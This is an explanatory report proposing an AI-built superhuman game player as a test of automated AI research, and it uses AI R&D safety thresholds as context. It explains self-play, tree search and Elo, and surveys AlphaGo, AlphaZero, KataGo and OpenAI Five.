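# Building a superhuman game player as a test of automated AI research

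## What the test asks and why anyone would want it

In this proposed test, an AI system has to build a superhuman game player without human help, to show whether it can carry out machine-learning research on its own. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn skills from data or practice. Research in it is largely a matter of deciding what to try, running experiments and acting on the results. Human teams have done this work on games for decades, and their programs now beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker.

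That system, the builder, receives a game that no program yet plays better than the best humans, and a fixed budget of computing time and money. It must design, write and train a program, the player, to compete at the game. After handing over the player, the builder cannot change it or help it compete. The attempt succeeds if the player is superhuman, meaning that it reliably beats the strongest humans under rules and time limits that the examiners state in advance. A weaker player is still graded by its strength, on a scale from beginner to champion.

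Nobody appears to have published a standard version of this test. The nearest usable specification is Gauntlet, a protocol that *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) uses to study coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software over long sessions. The builder gets a description of a game, a raw interface for observing and acting in it, an empty file and general-purpose programming tools, but no starter code or example player. Gauntlet then tests whatever the file contains at the end of the session in games on maps or random seeds that the builder never saw. During these games, the player makes no calls to the language model that wrote it.

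Gauntlet differs from the test described above in two ways. Its players face each game's built-in opponents, at rising levels of difficulty, so even a perfect score would not show that a player is superhuman. Huang and Xiao also show the builder no budget, because they want to see when it decides to stop. They are interested in the decisions behind the program, such as which experiments the builder runs and whether its own evidence justifies what it delivers.

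The AI researcher Eric Jang makes a more informal case for the same idea in *AutoGo*. It is a codebase for training a Go program, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, runs the experiments. Jang writes that the project "is about automating the Go researcher" and has little to do with Go itself. Go data takes few resources to generate and results come back quickly, yet the work involves much of what a large AI laboratory does: simple training methods on a large scale, many machines working together, data collection and simulated evaluation. Jang thinks that techniques for training Go networks faster will probably carry over to language models. This is still a prediction, and Jang also invites buyers for training environments of this kind. A human researcher gives Claude feedback throughout, so AutoGo doesn't test what Claude can do unaided.

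### Why measure automated research

People want such a test mostly because they are concerned about feedback. If AI systems could do the research that improves AI systems, each generation could speed up work on the next. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this argument for the case where the stock of computer chips stays constant. Soon after full automation, a company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and their discoveries would improve the software they run on. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further gain takes more effort. Forethought uses historical data to compare the two effects, and estimates that the efficiency of language-model software doubles about every six months, faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In its model, progress then accelerates.

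The estimate is rough, and Forethought raises two obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Forethought thinks workarounds are plausible for both. A Princeton-led group is more doubtful in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), pointing out that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If half the work of research cannot speed up, making the other half a hundred times faster does not quite double the overall rate.

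Developers take the possibility seriously enough to write it into their safety frameworks, which state what precautions they will take as their models grow more capable. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, the threshold for AI research and development is crossed if Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly lie in automation. Anthropic defines doubling as two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. Anthropic singles out AI research because an acceleration there could very quickly bring on every other danger in the policy.

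OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks several categories of capability, including AI self-improvement, and sets requirements at two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, this requirement also applies during development. Google DeepMind has separate levels for automating and accelerating machine-learning research. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026), the model card for DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

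It is hard to tell when a model has crossed lines like these. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier form of the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of OpenAI's framework, points out that in OpenAI's published assessment of GPT-5.5, outside evaluators examined the biological and cyber risks but not self-improvement.

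Outsiders can check the result of a game, because the player either wins or does not. Building the player is also a whole project, from a blank file to a finished system, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) names end-to-end research projects as an obvious gap in the existing evidence. The game is still only a proxy, used because the ability people care about is hard to measure directly. No safety framework mentioned here treats a superhuman player as proof that a model has crossed the framework's threshold.

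### Playing a game and building a player

AI systems that play games themselves attract a good deal of attention, and their results are easy to confuse with the ability tested here. For example, in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four Gemini 4 Argon agents the goal of defeating the Ender Dragon, the final enemy in Minecraft, a game of gathering, building and survival. The agents started in a newly generated world and succeeded without human intervention after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths, at a cost of about $520 in list prices.

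Most of the 2,783 programs the agents wrote along the way were closer to single moves in the game than to work on building a player. An agent would write a few lines of code to walk to a certain spot and mine the iron nearby, run them, read a text report of the result, and write the next program. The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, and the four agents called the model roughly 24,000 times before the win. The agents also made the important discoveries during play. About 21 hours in, one agent noticed that crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and worked out how to climb up and destroy them.

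Gemini 4 Argon was therefore the player throughout, and play would have stopped without it. In the test this report covers, the builder has to put everything the player will need into the program before the first exam game, including responses to situations the builder has never seen. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because the Minecraft agents did build some lasting tools. They kept 42 helper functions running between programs, and one of these, a counter that shut down leftover code, appears in 1,519 of the programs. But the model still made the decisions when it used these tools.

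The two kinds of trial measure different abilities. Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence (2026), values game play mainly as a measure of in-context learning, meaning how much an agent improves over several hours of trial and error without special training for the game. A builder may need that ability too, but it must also turn what it learns into a program that plays on its own. The Minecraft result does not establish superhuman play, because the dragon is a scripted enemy and the human record for a random world is under seven minutes.

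### Two meanings of "solved"

The test calls for an unsolved game, and "solved" has two meanings. In game theory, a game is solved when its outcome under perfect play is known. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), for example, is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. In discussions of AI, people often call a game solved once programs beat every human at it. Go on its full-size board is solved only in this second sense, because its outcome under perfect play remains unknown. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) dates superhuman play to 2017 at the latest, more than 30 years after programs reached the level of a human beginner.

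Here an unsolved game is one in which no program yet beats the best humans. The test requires one because a builder could otherwise download a champion program or copy its published design. Some copying is still possible, because methods that worked for one game often suit another.

### How a player learns from its own games

Many strong players learn by self-play, improving by playing copies of themselves. Noughts and crosses is small enough to show how this works.

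The builder starts with a simulator, a fast program that runs the game. For noughts and crosses, it stores the nine squares, lists the legal moves, places each mark and reports the result as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Speed matters because self-play can take millions of games. A recent program that plays the board game Stratego used 163 million, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

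The builder then creates two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. The policy network takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. The value network takes the same position and estimates the final result on the scale from −1 to +1. Both start with random weights, so at first the policy network favours no move strongly and the value network's estimates are meaningless and close to zero.

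Suppose that in an early practice game, crosses hold the top-left and centre squares, noughts hold the top-middle and top-right, and it is crosses' turn. Five squares are empty, and the untrained policy network gives each a probability of about 0.2. Before moving, the player searches by trying out continuations in the simulator. A cross in the bottom-right corner completes a diagonal, and the simulator returns +1. The other four moves lead to boards that the value network rates near zero. The search therefore gives the corner a strong preference, say 0.9, and crosses play there and win.

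The program saves each board from the game along with the preferences that the search produced and the final result. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy network's weights slightly, so that the probability of the corner move on this board rises from 0.2 towards 0.9. It also adjusts the value network slightly, so that its estimate rises from zero towards +1. The improved networks then play both sides of new games, which supply new data, and the cycle repeats.

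Over many rounds, what the networks learn about endings spreads back to earlier positions. One move earlier in the same game, noughts hold only the top-middle square and must choose where to play. At first nothing favours blocking the diagonal. Once the value network rates the later board as a win for crosses, a search from the earlier board shows that leaving the corner open is a mistake, so noughts block it. Eventually both sides should block every threat, so that the practice games end in draws.

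A computer can check every position in noughts and crosses, so nobody needs a neural network for it. Networks become useful when a game has too many positions to list, because they can estimate the value of boards that never came up in training. In a real project, the builder also has to make decisions that this loop doesn't cover. The builder can start with imitation learning, in which the player first learns to predict human moves, or let the player practise from nothing, and can also leave out search. If the game has hidden cards or pieces, the builder has to find a way for the player to reason about what it cannot see. Much of the difficulty lies in these choices, since the loop itself is in textbooks.

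### Measuring a player's strength

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts a score. If player A has rating Ra and player B has rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If A has a rating of 2,100 and B one of 1,900, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so A should score 76 points in 100 games. The formula also works in reverse. Jang reports that the best AutoGo model wins 77% of its games against a recent version of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, which corresponds to a lead of about 210 points.

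A rating summarises a player's results against the opponents it has met, so it can fail to reflect a weakness that none of them found. Exploitability is how much a player loses to an opponent that has found its weaknesses. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it is defined exactly as the difference between the result that perfect play would guarantee and the result the player gets against the best possible counter-strategy.

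Rock, paper, scissors is a simple example of how exploitability is calculated. If a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, perfect play guarantees an average of zero. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best counter-strategy is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds, draws a quarter and loses a quarter. The opponent gains an average of 0.25 a round, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player that chooses each option a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. In large games nobody can compute the best counter-strategy exactly, so researchers search for a strong one, and its average gain is only a minimum for the player's true exploitability.

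### What a win would have to involve

A superhuman player would show that the builder had finished a difficult project, but difficult projects differ in how much original thought they require. In his May 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark separates engineering from research. He believes AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but finds it unclear how much of the research it can automate. He also argues that the field advances mostly by scaling up systems that work and fixing what breaks, with only occasional radical new ideas. If he is right, a builder could get a long way without much originality.

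Jang's Go project gives an early indication of where the difficulty might lie. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's introduction to an interview with Jang, language models already handled tasks such as running experiments and tuning numerical settings fairly well, but they still struggled to choose the next question and to abandon a dead end. This is an impression from one project, but it suggests checking the record of any attempt, by people or a machine, for what work success required and how much of that work was research.

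## Go: from AlphaGo to AlphaZero and KataGo

Go is unusually well documented. Four programs built between 2015 and 2019 used versions of one method, and their developers published a detailed account of each. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. Chess programs handle the same problem by looking some way ahead and scoring the positions they reach. Before 2016, researchers generally believed Go was too complex for this approach, because nobody could score its positions well enough.

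### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full-size board without a handicap. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes three stages of training, each on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

In the first stage, imitation learning, a policy network learned to predict human moves from about 28 million positions in games on an online Go server. After three weeks, it chose the human's move 57% of the time. Its input included hand-made features, such as how many stones a move would capture. In the second stage, which took a day, the network played 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's less likely. The resulting network beat the one from the first stage in more than 80% of games.

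The third stage produced a value network, but the first attempt failed. The team trained the network on complete human games, in which successive positions differ by one stone but share a result, and the network memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated more than 30 million self-play games and trained on a single position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. This training took a week. The three stages together took about four GPU-years, equivalent to one GPU running for four years, not counting the generation of the 30 million games.

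AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, running on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. This was not evidence of superhuman play, because Fan Hui held only the second-lowest of nine professional ranks. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, provided stronger evidence in March 2016 when it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

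The 2016 paper has 20 authors. It credits 12 of them with the neural networks, eight with the search and four with the system for measuring strength, and several people appear in more than one group.

### How the search chooses a move

AlphaGo looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. It does this in many short passes, called simulations. In each one, the program starts at the current board and repeatedly picks the move *a* with the highest value of

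Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

until it reaches the edge of the tree. Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations found after that move, and P(a) is the probability that the policy network gives it. N(a) is the number of simulations that have already tried the move, N is the total for all moves from the same position, and c is a constant that controls how readily the search explores. The program evaluates the position at the edge, updates the averages along the path and starts again from the top. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

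Suppose that c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its score is 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. Move B has a probability of 0.1, four visits and an average value of 0.05, so its score is 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.25. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though A has the higher average so far. If B leads to bad positions, its average falls, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and the search goes back to A. If the positions are good, B keeps getting visits and may overtake A.

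AlphaGo evaluated each position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a random playout, in which a crude but very fast policy played the game to the end. For P, the team used the network that imitated humans because it worked better inside the search, even though the self-play version was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans consider a range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

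### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published a simpler and much stronger program. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed four parts of the earlier design:

- **Human games.** AlphaGo Zero started from random play. For comparison, the team trained an identical network on human games. It was stronger at first and always better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours.
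- **Hand-made features.** The input was just the stones on the board, now and over the last few moves, and whose turn it was.
- **Separate networks.** One network with two outputs replaced the policy and value networks, which added about 600 Elo points. A newer network design, borrowed from image recognition, added another 600 or so.
- **Random playouts.** The search relied on the network's value estimate alone.

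The program could learn without human games because its own search provided better training targets. A network learns nothing from copying its own output. For example, if it gives move B a probability of 0.1 and the training target is also 0.1, its weights don't change. AlphaGo's second stage provided only a crude signal, because a single result covered every move in the game, good or bad. A search provides a separate target for each position, as in the noughts and crosses example, with each move's target based on its share of the search's visits. Training on these targets gives the next search a better starting guess, so it spends less time on poor moves and usually finds even better ones.

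Training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error between the game's result z and the network's estimate v. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search probabilities π. The third, scaled by a small constant k, penalizes large weights θ.

Search made the network play far better, raising the final version's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. That comparison allowed five seconds of search per move, while training used about 0.4 seconds, so the gap was probably smaller during training, but it was still large enough for the network to learn from. The change was also gradual, since the team had already trained AlphaGo Lee's value network on games that AlphaGo played with search, and had repeated the process several times.

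AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and then beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. AlphaGo Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. The AlphaGo Zero paper has 17 authors, including seven who worked on the learning algorithm, four who worked on the search, and Fan Hui, who worked on evaluation.

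The cost is harder to establish. Scientific American's *AI versus AI* reported that training involved four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, but those were in the machine that played the matches. Training the network took 64 GPUs, and DeepMind did not publish how many machines played the practice games. At 0.4 seconds a move and perhaps 200 moves a game, playing 4.9 million games in three days would require about 1,500 games in progress at any moment. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an outside estimate, puts the cost of the computing needed to replicate the experiments at around $35 million. All these figures describe final-run compute, the computation that trained the published player, and leave out earlier experiments, including a preliminary run that DeepMind used to tune the search.

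### AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero still used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board makes no difference to the rules, which gave it eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero dropped this so that the same program could also learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess), which lack these symmetries. It also dropped nearly all tuning for individual games and the test that each new network had to pass before it could generate practice games. Finally, it changed the value estimate slightly to allow for draws.

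*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported a Go run of 34 hours and 21 million games, with 5,000 TPUs playing the games and 64 newer ones training the network. AlphaZero beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, so losing the symmetry trick had not made it weaker. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), reported a Go run of 13 days, with 16 TPUs for training, and a score of 61%. On 5,000 TPUs, 34 hours is about 19 TPU-years and 13 days is about 178, so any estimate of AlphaZero's compute depends heavily on which run it refers to.

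In the chess match reported in the journal version, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program. It won 155, lost six and drew the rest. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the leading shogi program. Four people designed the algorithm and four wrote the program. Three did both, so five people did the core of the work. The others advised, ran experiments or managed the project.

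### Copying the method, and KataGo

On October 20, 2017, two days after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a programmer outside the company, posted a reconstruction of its network to a computer Go mailing list. The obstacle to reproducing AlphaGo Zero was evidently computing time rather than understanding the design. *Zero performance* (Pascutto, 2017) estimated that a good consumer graphics card would need about 9.3 seconds for each practice move. At 200 moves a game, one card would take some 1,700 years to play 29 million games. Pascutto therefore started Leela Zero, a public project that spread the work over volunteers' computers and ran for years.

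Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks and played 20 million games. According to Facebook (2019), an earlier prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. The final model beat that prototype 60% of the time.

KataGo, largely the work of David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, then greatly reduced the computing power the method needed. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reports a run of 4.2 million games over 19 days on an average of 26 to 27 GPUs. The run took about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly a fiftieth of the 74 that ELF OpenGo used on the same type of GPU. KataGo won between 60% and 64% of its games in three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo. A weaker prototype of ELF OpenGo had won all its games against leading professionals, so there is little doubt that KataGo was superhuman, though KataGo's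 own evidence comes from games against other programs.

To find out how much each improvement contributed to the saving, Wu did shorter training runs of about two days, each with one improvement removed, and estimated how much longer training took to reach the same strength without it.

| Improvement | What it does | Training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the length of searches | Searches deeply on a quarter of moves and quickly on the rest, so that more games finish | 1.37 times as long |
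| Forced exploration with pruning | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then deletes those visits from the training target unless the move proves good | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | Gives every part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | Trains the network to predict who will hold each point and by how much the game will end | 1.65 times |
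| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Supplies facts such as which stones a player can trap, and ends finished games sooner | 1.55 times |

The first of these, for example, addresses a conflict between training the value estimate and training the policy. A practice game produces only one result, so the value estimate improves fastest with many quick games. Training the policy requires deep searches, because the result of a shallow search rarely differs from the network's first guess. AlphaZero used searches of the same length for every move as a compromise. Wu used quick searches to finish games and took policy targets only from deep ones.

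The six factors multiply to a speed-up of about 9.1, well short of 50. Wu thinks the short runs understate the gains because the effects of several improvements were still growing when the runs stopped. He attributes some of the remaining difference to infrastructure and implementation. He lacked the resources to rerun the older systems to check. The factor of 50 is therefore well supported as a comparison between two finished projects, but only partly explained.

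Even with this saving, reaching top strength still took a lot of compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's later networks took more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, or about 41 GPU-years. Even after that much training, they remained vulnerable to adversarial policies.

### Inventing a method and applying it

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what had stopped others from building AlphaGo Zero. He suggested two possible answers, Google's chips or DeepMind's expertise in making existing ideas work. Later events suggest the chips mattered more. Pascutto had the network within days, Facebook matched the result once it committed enough hardware, and Wu reduced the amount of hardware needed. Expertise still mattered to some extent, because bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of Leela Zero's training.

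DeepMind's work in 2016 and 2017 was research because the team did not know which choices would succeed. It had to discover that a value network would memorise whole games, and that the weaker policy network worked better in the search. Earlier studies had warned that self-play could make a program cycle through the same strategies or forget what it had learned, and only a full training run could show that AlphaGo Zero would avoid these problems. Tree search and move prediction were already established in Go, and *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, May 2017) had applied a similar training loop to the board game Hex, but no method was known to work at this scale.

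A builder today has a published recipe. The papers give the selection formula, the training objective, the network sizes and most of the numerical settings, and KataGo's code is free to download. By the time Wu wrote his paper, several people had already used that code to train players of strong amateur level from scratch, within days on a single GPU. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) now covers AlphaZero. If a builder used this recipe to produce a superhuman player of a new board game, it would have written a fast simulator, encoded the board sensibly, kept its hardware busy and found its own bugs. That is a serious engineering project, but it would be weak evidence that the builder could have invented the method.

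KataGo falls in between, and is probably a better standard than AlphaGo for judging an automated researcher on a modest budget. Wu started from the published recipe, worked out where it wasted computation, adapted several ideas from other people's work and tested each change separately. A builder that did the same, and beat the standard recipe by a wide margin on equal hardware, would show some research ability even without a new method. Some of its gains might come from knowledge of the game. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as a sign that a simple design could make centuries of human knowledge unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero did reach superhuman strength without that knowledge, but Wu's results show that knowledge of Go still saved a good deal of computing time.

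How much a builder must work out beyond the recipe also depends on the game. Go has exact rules that the programs could simulate, two opposing players who take turns, and a board that both can see in full. The tree search described here may need changes for a game that lacks any of these.

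## Dota 2: OpenAI Five

Dota 2 differs from Go on most of these points, and OpenAI Five, the player OpenAI built for it, used no tree search. In this video game from Valve, two teams of five fight in real time. Each person controls a hero, a character with its own abilities, and collects gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at a version of the game that left out most of the heroes.

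### Why the game was hard

A match lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times per match, whereas a game of Go takes about 150 moves. A decision to gather gold instead of fighting may help the team only thousands of steps later, so it is hard to tell which actions contributed to a win. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions per step in real matches, depending on the hero. Each team also sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and its five heroes have to work together.

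Dota 2 was also slow to simulate. Its rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, so OpenAI trained its agents on Valve's own program instead of writing a fast copy. According to OpenAI (2018), each step of the game took milliseconds to run, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go engine. In addition, Valve changed the game about every two weeks.

### How the player learned

The player was a neural network with about 159 million weights. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible game, such as positions and health, and produced an action and an estimate of future reward. It had a memory, which helped it account for things that were no longer visible. Five copies of the network, with identical weights but separate memories, controlled the five heroes. An extra input identified each copy's hero. The copies pooled part of their processed inputs, so each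 could respond to the few details that only another copy received.

Training ran as a continuous loop:

1. Rollout workers, which were ordinary processors, ran the practice matches. In 80% of matches the player faced its current self, and in the rest an older version, so that it would not forget how to beat earlier strategies.
2. A pool of GPUs ran the network and chose the heroes' actions.
3. The rollout workers sent the results, about 34 seconds of play at a time, to a second pool of GPUs, the optimisers, which calculated how to adjust the weights.
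4. After every 32 adjustments, the optimisers published new weights, and the GPUs that chose the actions fetched them.

The optimisers used an existing algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). It makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than the network had estimated, and less likely if it brought less. It also discourages large changes. For example, if the network gave an attack a probability of 0.10 and the attack brought more reward than estimated, raising that probability above 0.12 on the same data would not further improve the score PPO maximizes, under OpenAI's settings.

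It is hard to tell from a win or loss after 20,000 steps which steps helped, so OpenAI used reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards. The system received 5 points for a win, −1 for a hero's death, 0.006 for each unit of gold and 6 for destroying a barracks. Because heroes earn far more points late in a match, OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. A barracks destroyed at 30 minutes was worth 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3. OpenAI then subtracted the other team's average reward, which made the rewards zero-sum.

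A setting called team spirit, τ, controlled how far the heroes shared rewards:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average.

If one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing, the team average is 2. With τ at 0.3, that hero receives 7.6 points and each teammate receives 0.6. With τ at 1, all five receive 2. OpenAI started τ at 0.3, because individual rewards give a clearer signal while the heroes are still learning to fight, and raised it to 1 over the run. It also gradually extended the period over which future rewards counted, from one minute to 14.

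The team chose the intermediate rewards at the start, using its own knowledge of the game, and kept them throughout. In a small experiment that rewarded only wins, the player still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, but it needed much more practice. Intermediate rewards therefore saved computation, and a later project on the strategy game Generals.io could drop them once it had a faster simulator.

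### Surgery and the ten-month run

The main run lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019, with about 180 days of actual training. Between 480 and 1,536 GPUs optimised the model, a similar number chose its actions, and at least 80,000 processors ran the matches. OpenAI (2019) reports that the system played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 in total.

By the time OpenAI Five played the world champions, its optimisers had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, so the total was about 6.7 × 10²² operations. This figure covers only the optimisers, which accounted for about 30% of spending on the run, and it leaves out earlier runs that the team abandoned.

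Over those ten months, Valve kept updating the game, and OpenAI kept adding inputs, actions and items. Restarting training after each change would have been far too expensive, so the team developed "surgery", a set of methods for fitting a trained network to a new design without losing its skill.

Adding an input was the easy case. Suppose part of the network computes 0.5 × health − 0.2 × distance, and the team wants to add the time until a bonus appears. Surgery gives the new input a weight of zero, so the output doesn't change. Training then moves the weight away from zero if the information is useful.

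Some changes could only be approximate. In August 2018 the team doubled the size of the network's memory, increasing the number of weights from about 44 million to 157 million. The team set the new weights to small random values, because zeros would have kept all the new units identical. It made these values as large as it could without noticeably weakening the player.

New actions also caused problems. When OpenAI first let the network control buyback, which returns a dead hero to the game for a fee, the network used it badly and began to change its whole strategy around that misuse. OpenAI solved this by allowing the action in a small share of practice matches and slowly increasing that share, going back if the network played worse.

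The team carried out more than 20 successful surgeries and many failed ones. The last game update came eight days before the championship match. Surgery could not easily remove anything from the network, so obsolete inputs stayed in it. A team member later found that setting 128 leftover weights to zero made the player better, though nobody could explain why. The changed version won about 55% of its games against the original.

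### What Rerun measured

After the main run, OpenAI trained a second player from random weights, using the final code, network design and game version. This run, called Rerun, lasted from May 18 to July 12, 2019. (One passage in the paper gives June 12 as the end date, which doesn't fit the reported length of two months.) Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original's computation, and its player won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The player was still improving when the team stopped the run.

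Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting training after each of 20 major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten, though they acknowledge that they would have made fewer changes in that case. But surgery evidently limited how strong the player became, since the original levelled off below Rerun's strength.

Rerun also allows a rare comparison of final-run compute with research compute. The code, inputs and settings that made Rerun so efficient came from the longer run, which had used about 820 petaflop/s-days by the time OpenAI shut it down. Together, the two runs used more than six times as much compute as Rerun alone, not counting smaller experiments. A compute budget based on Rerun would therefore be much too small for a builder that had to make the same discoveries.

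Even Rerun was beyond a modest budget. It used 1,024 GPUs for about 55 days, or roughly 150 GPU-years if they ran throughout. It also used 51,200 processors to run the matches. KataGo's main run took 1.4 GPU-years, though on different types of GPU.

### People, time and money

The paper has 25 authors. It credits 16 with an earlier player for one-against-one matches and 14 with OpenAI Five, counting five people who worked on both. It does not record how much time each person spent, so the total labour is unknown.

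OpenAI gives no start date for the project either, but its first agent was beating simple programs by March 2017. That August, the one-against-one player defeated the professional Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, as PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2* recounts. A five-hero version first beat OpenAI's hand-written program in April 2018. The whole effort therefore took at least two years, including ten months for the main run.

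The cost in dollars is also undocumented, but court filings made public in 2026 include an early estimate. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Microsoft in 2017 for computing for the five-player phase, which he said would need "something like $300M" at list prices. He gave this figure before the work began, and Microsoft's customers often paid less than list price. OpenAI had an earlier deal for $60 million of services at $10 million. GeekWire reports that Microsoft turned down the 2017 request and OpenAI went to Google instead.

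### The matches

OpenAI Five lost both its matches at The International, the world championship, in August 2018. It then trained for much longer, and from October it won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams. The last two were against OG, the reigning champions, on April 13, 2019. The AI researcher Alex Irpan (2019) points out that one ranking had OG 11th at the time. He doubts that this matters much, because in earlier projects the improvement from semi-professional to professional strength had come mostly from more training.

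Two games against a champion could easily fail to expose a weakness, so OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of these wins, the humans left before the end, sometimes just after the heroes were chosen. Without those games, the win rate was 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat the program at least once. Most of the public players were far below professional level, so the result is better evidence of reliability than of superhuman strength.

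### The dispute over the restricted game

Berner and colleagues call the result superhuman. The main objection is that OpenAI Five never played the full game. It supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and the rules excluded four items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts also controlled item purchases, ability upgrades and the courier that delivers items.

The limit on heroes made choosing a team much simpler. Teams take turns choosing heroes before a match, and professionals treat this as a major part of strategy. With 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams, so OpenAI computed the player's estimated chance of winning for every one and used the resulting table to pick heroes. With 117 heroes the table would need about 22 quadrillion entries. The choice of heroes matters a good deal. OpenAI reported that in August 2018, after winning two games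 against a strong team, OpenAI Five lost the third when the audience deliberately gave it poor heroes.

A strong amateur player made a similar complaint in *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot*, a June 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that the restrictions removed much of the long-term planning. OpenAI conceded that month that the limited pool made the game "very different" from elite play. It later loosened the rules and added several missing parts of the game, but item buying, one of the player's examples, remained scripted.

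OpenAI had mixed evidence on whether its method would have worked with more heroes. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes was only about 20% slower than with 17, but the experiment covered only early training and the test games used just five heroes. When the team tried to expand the pool to 25, the new heroes reached around the 95th percentile of human players after several weeks of training, which was too far below professional level for them to be ready for the OG match. OpenAI suspected that the network was too small or that the new heroes needed more practice, but did not have time to find out.

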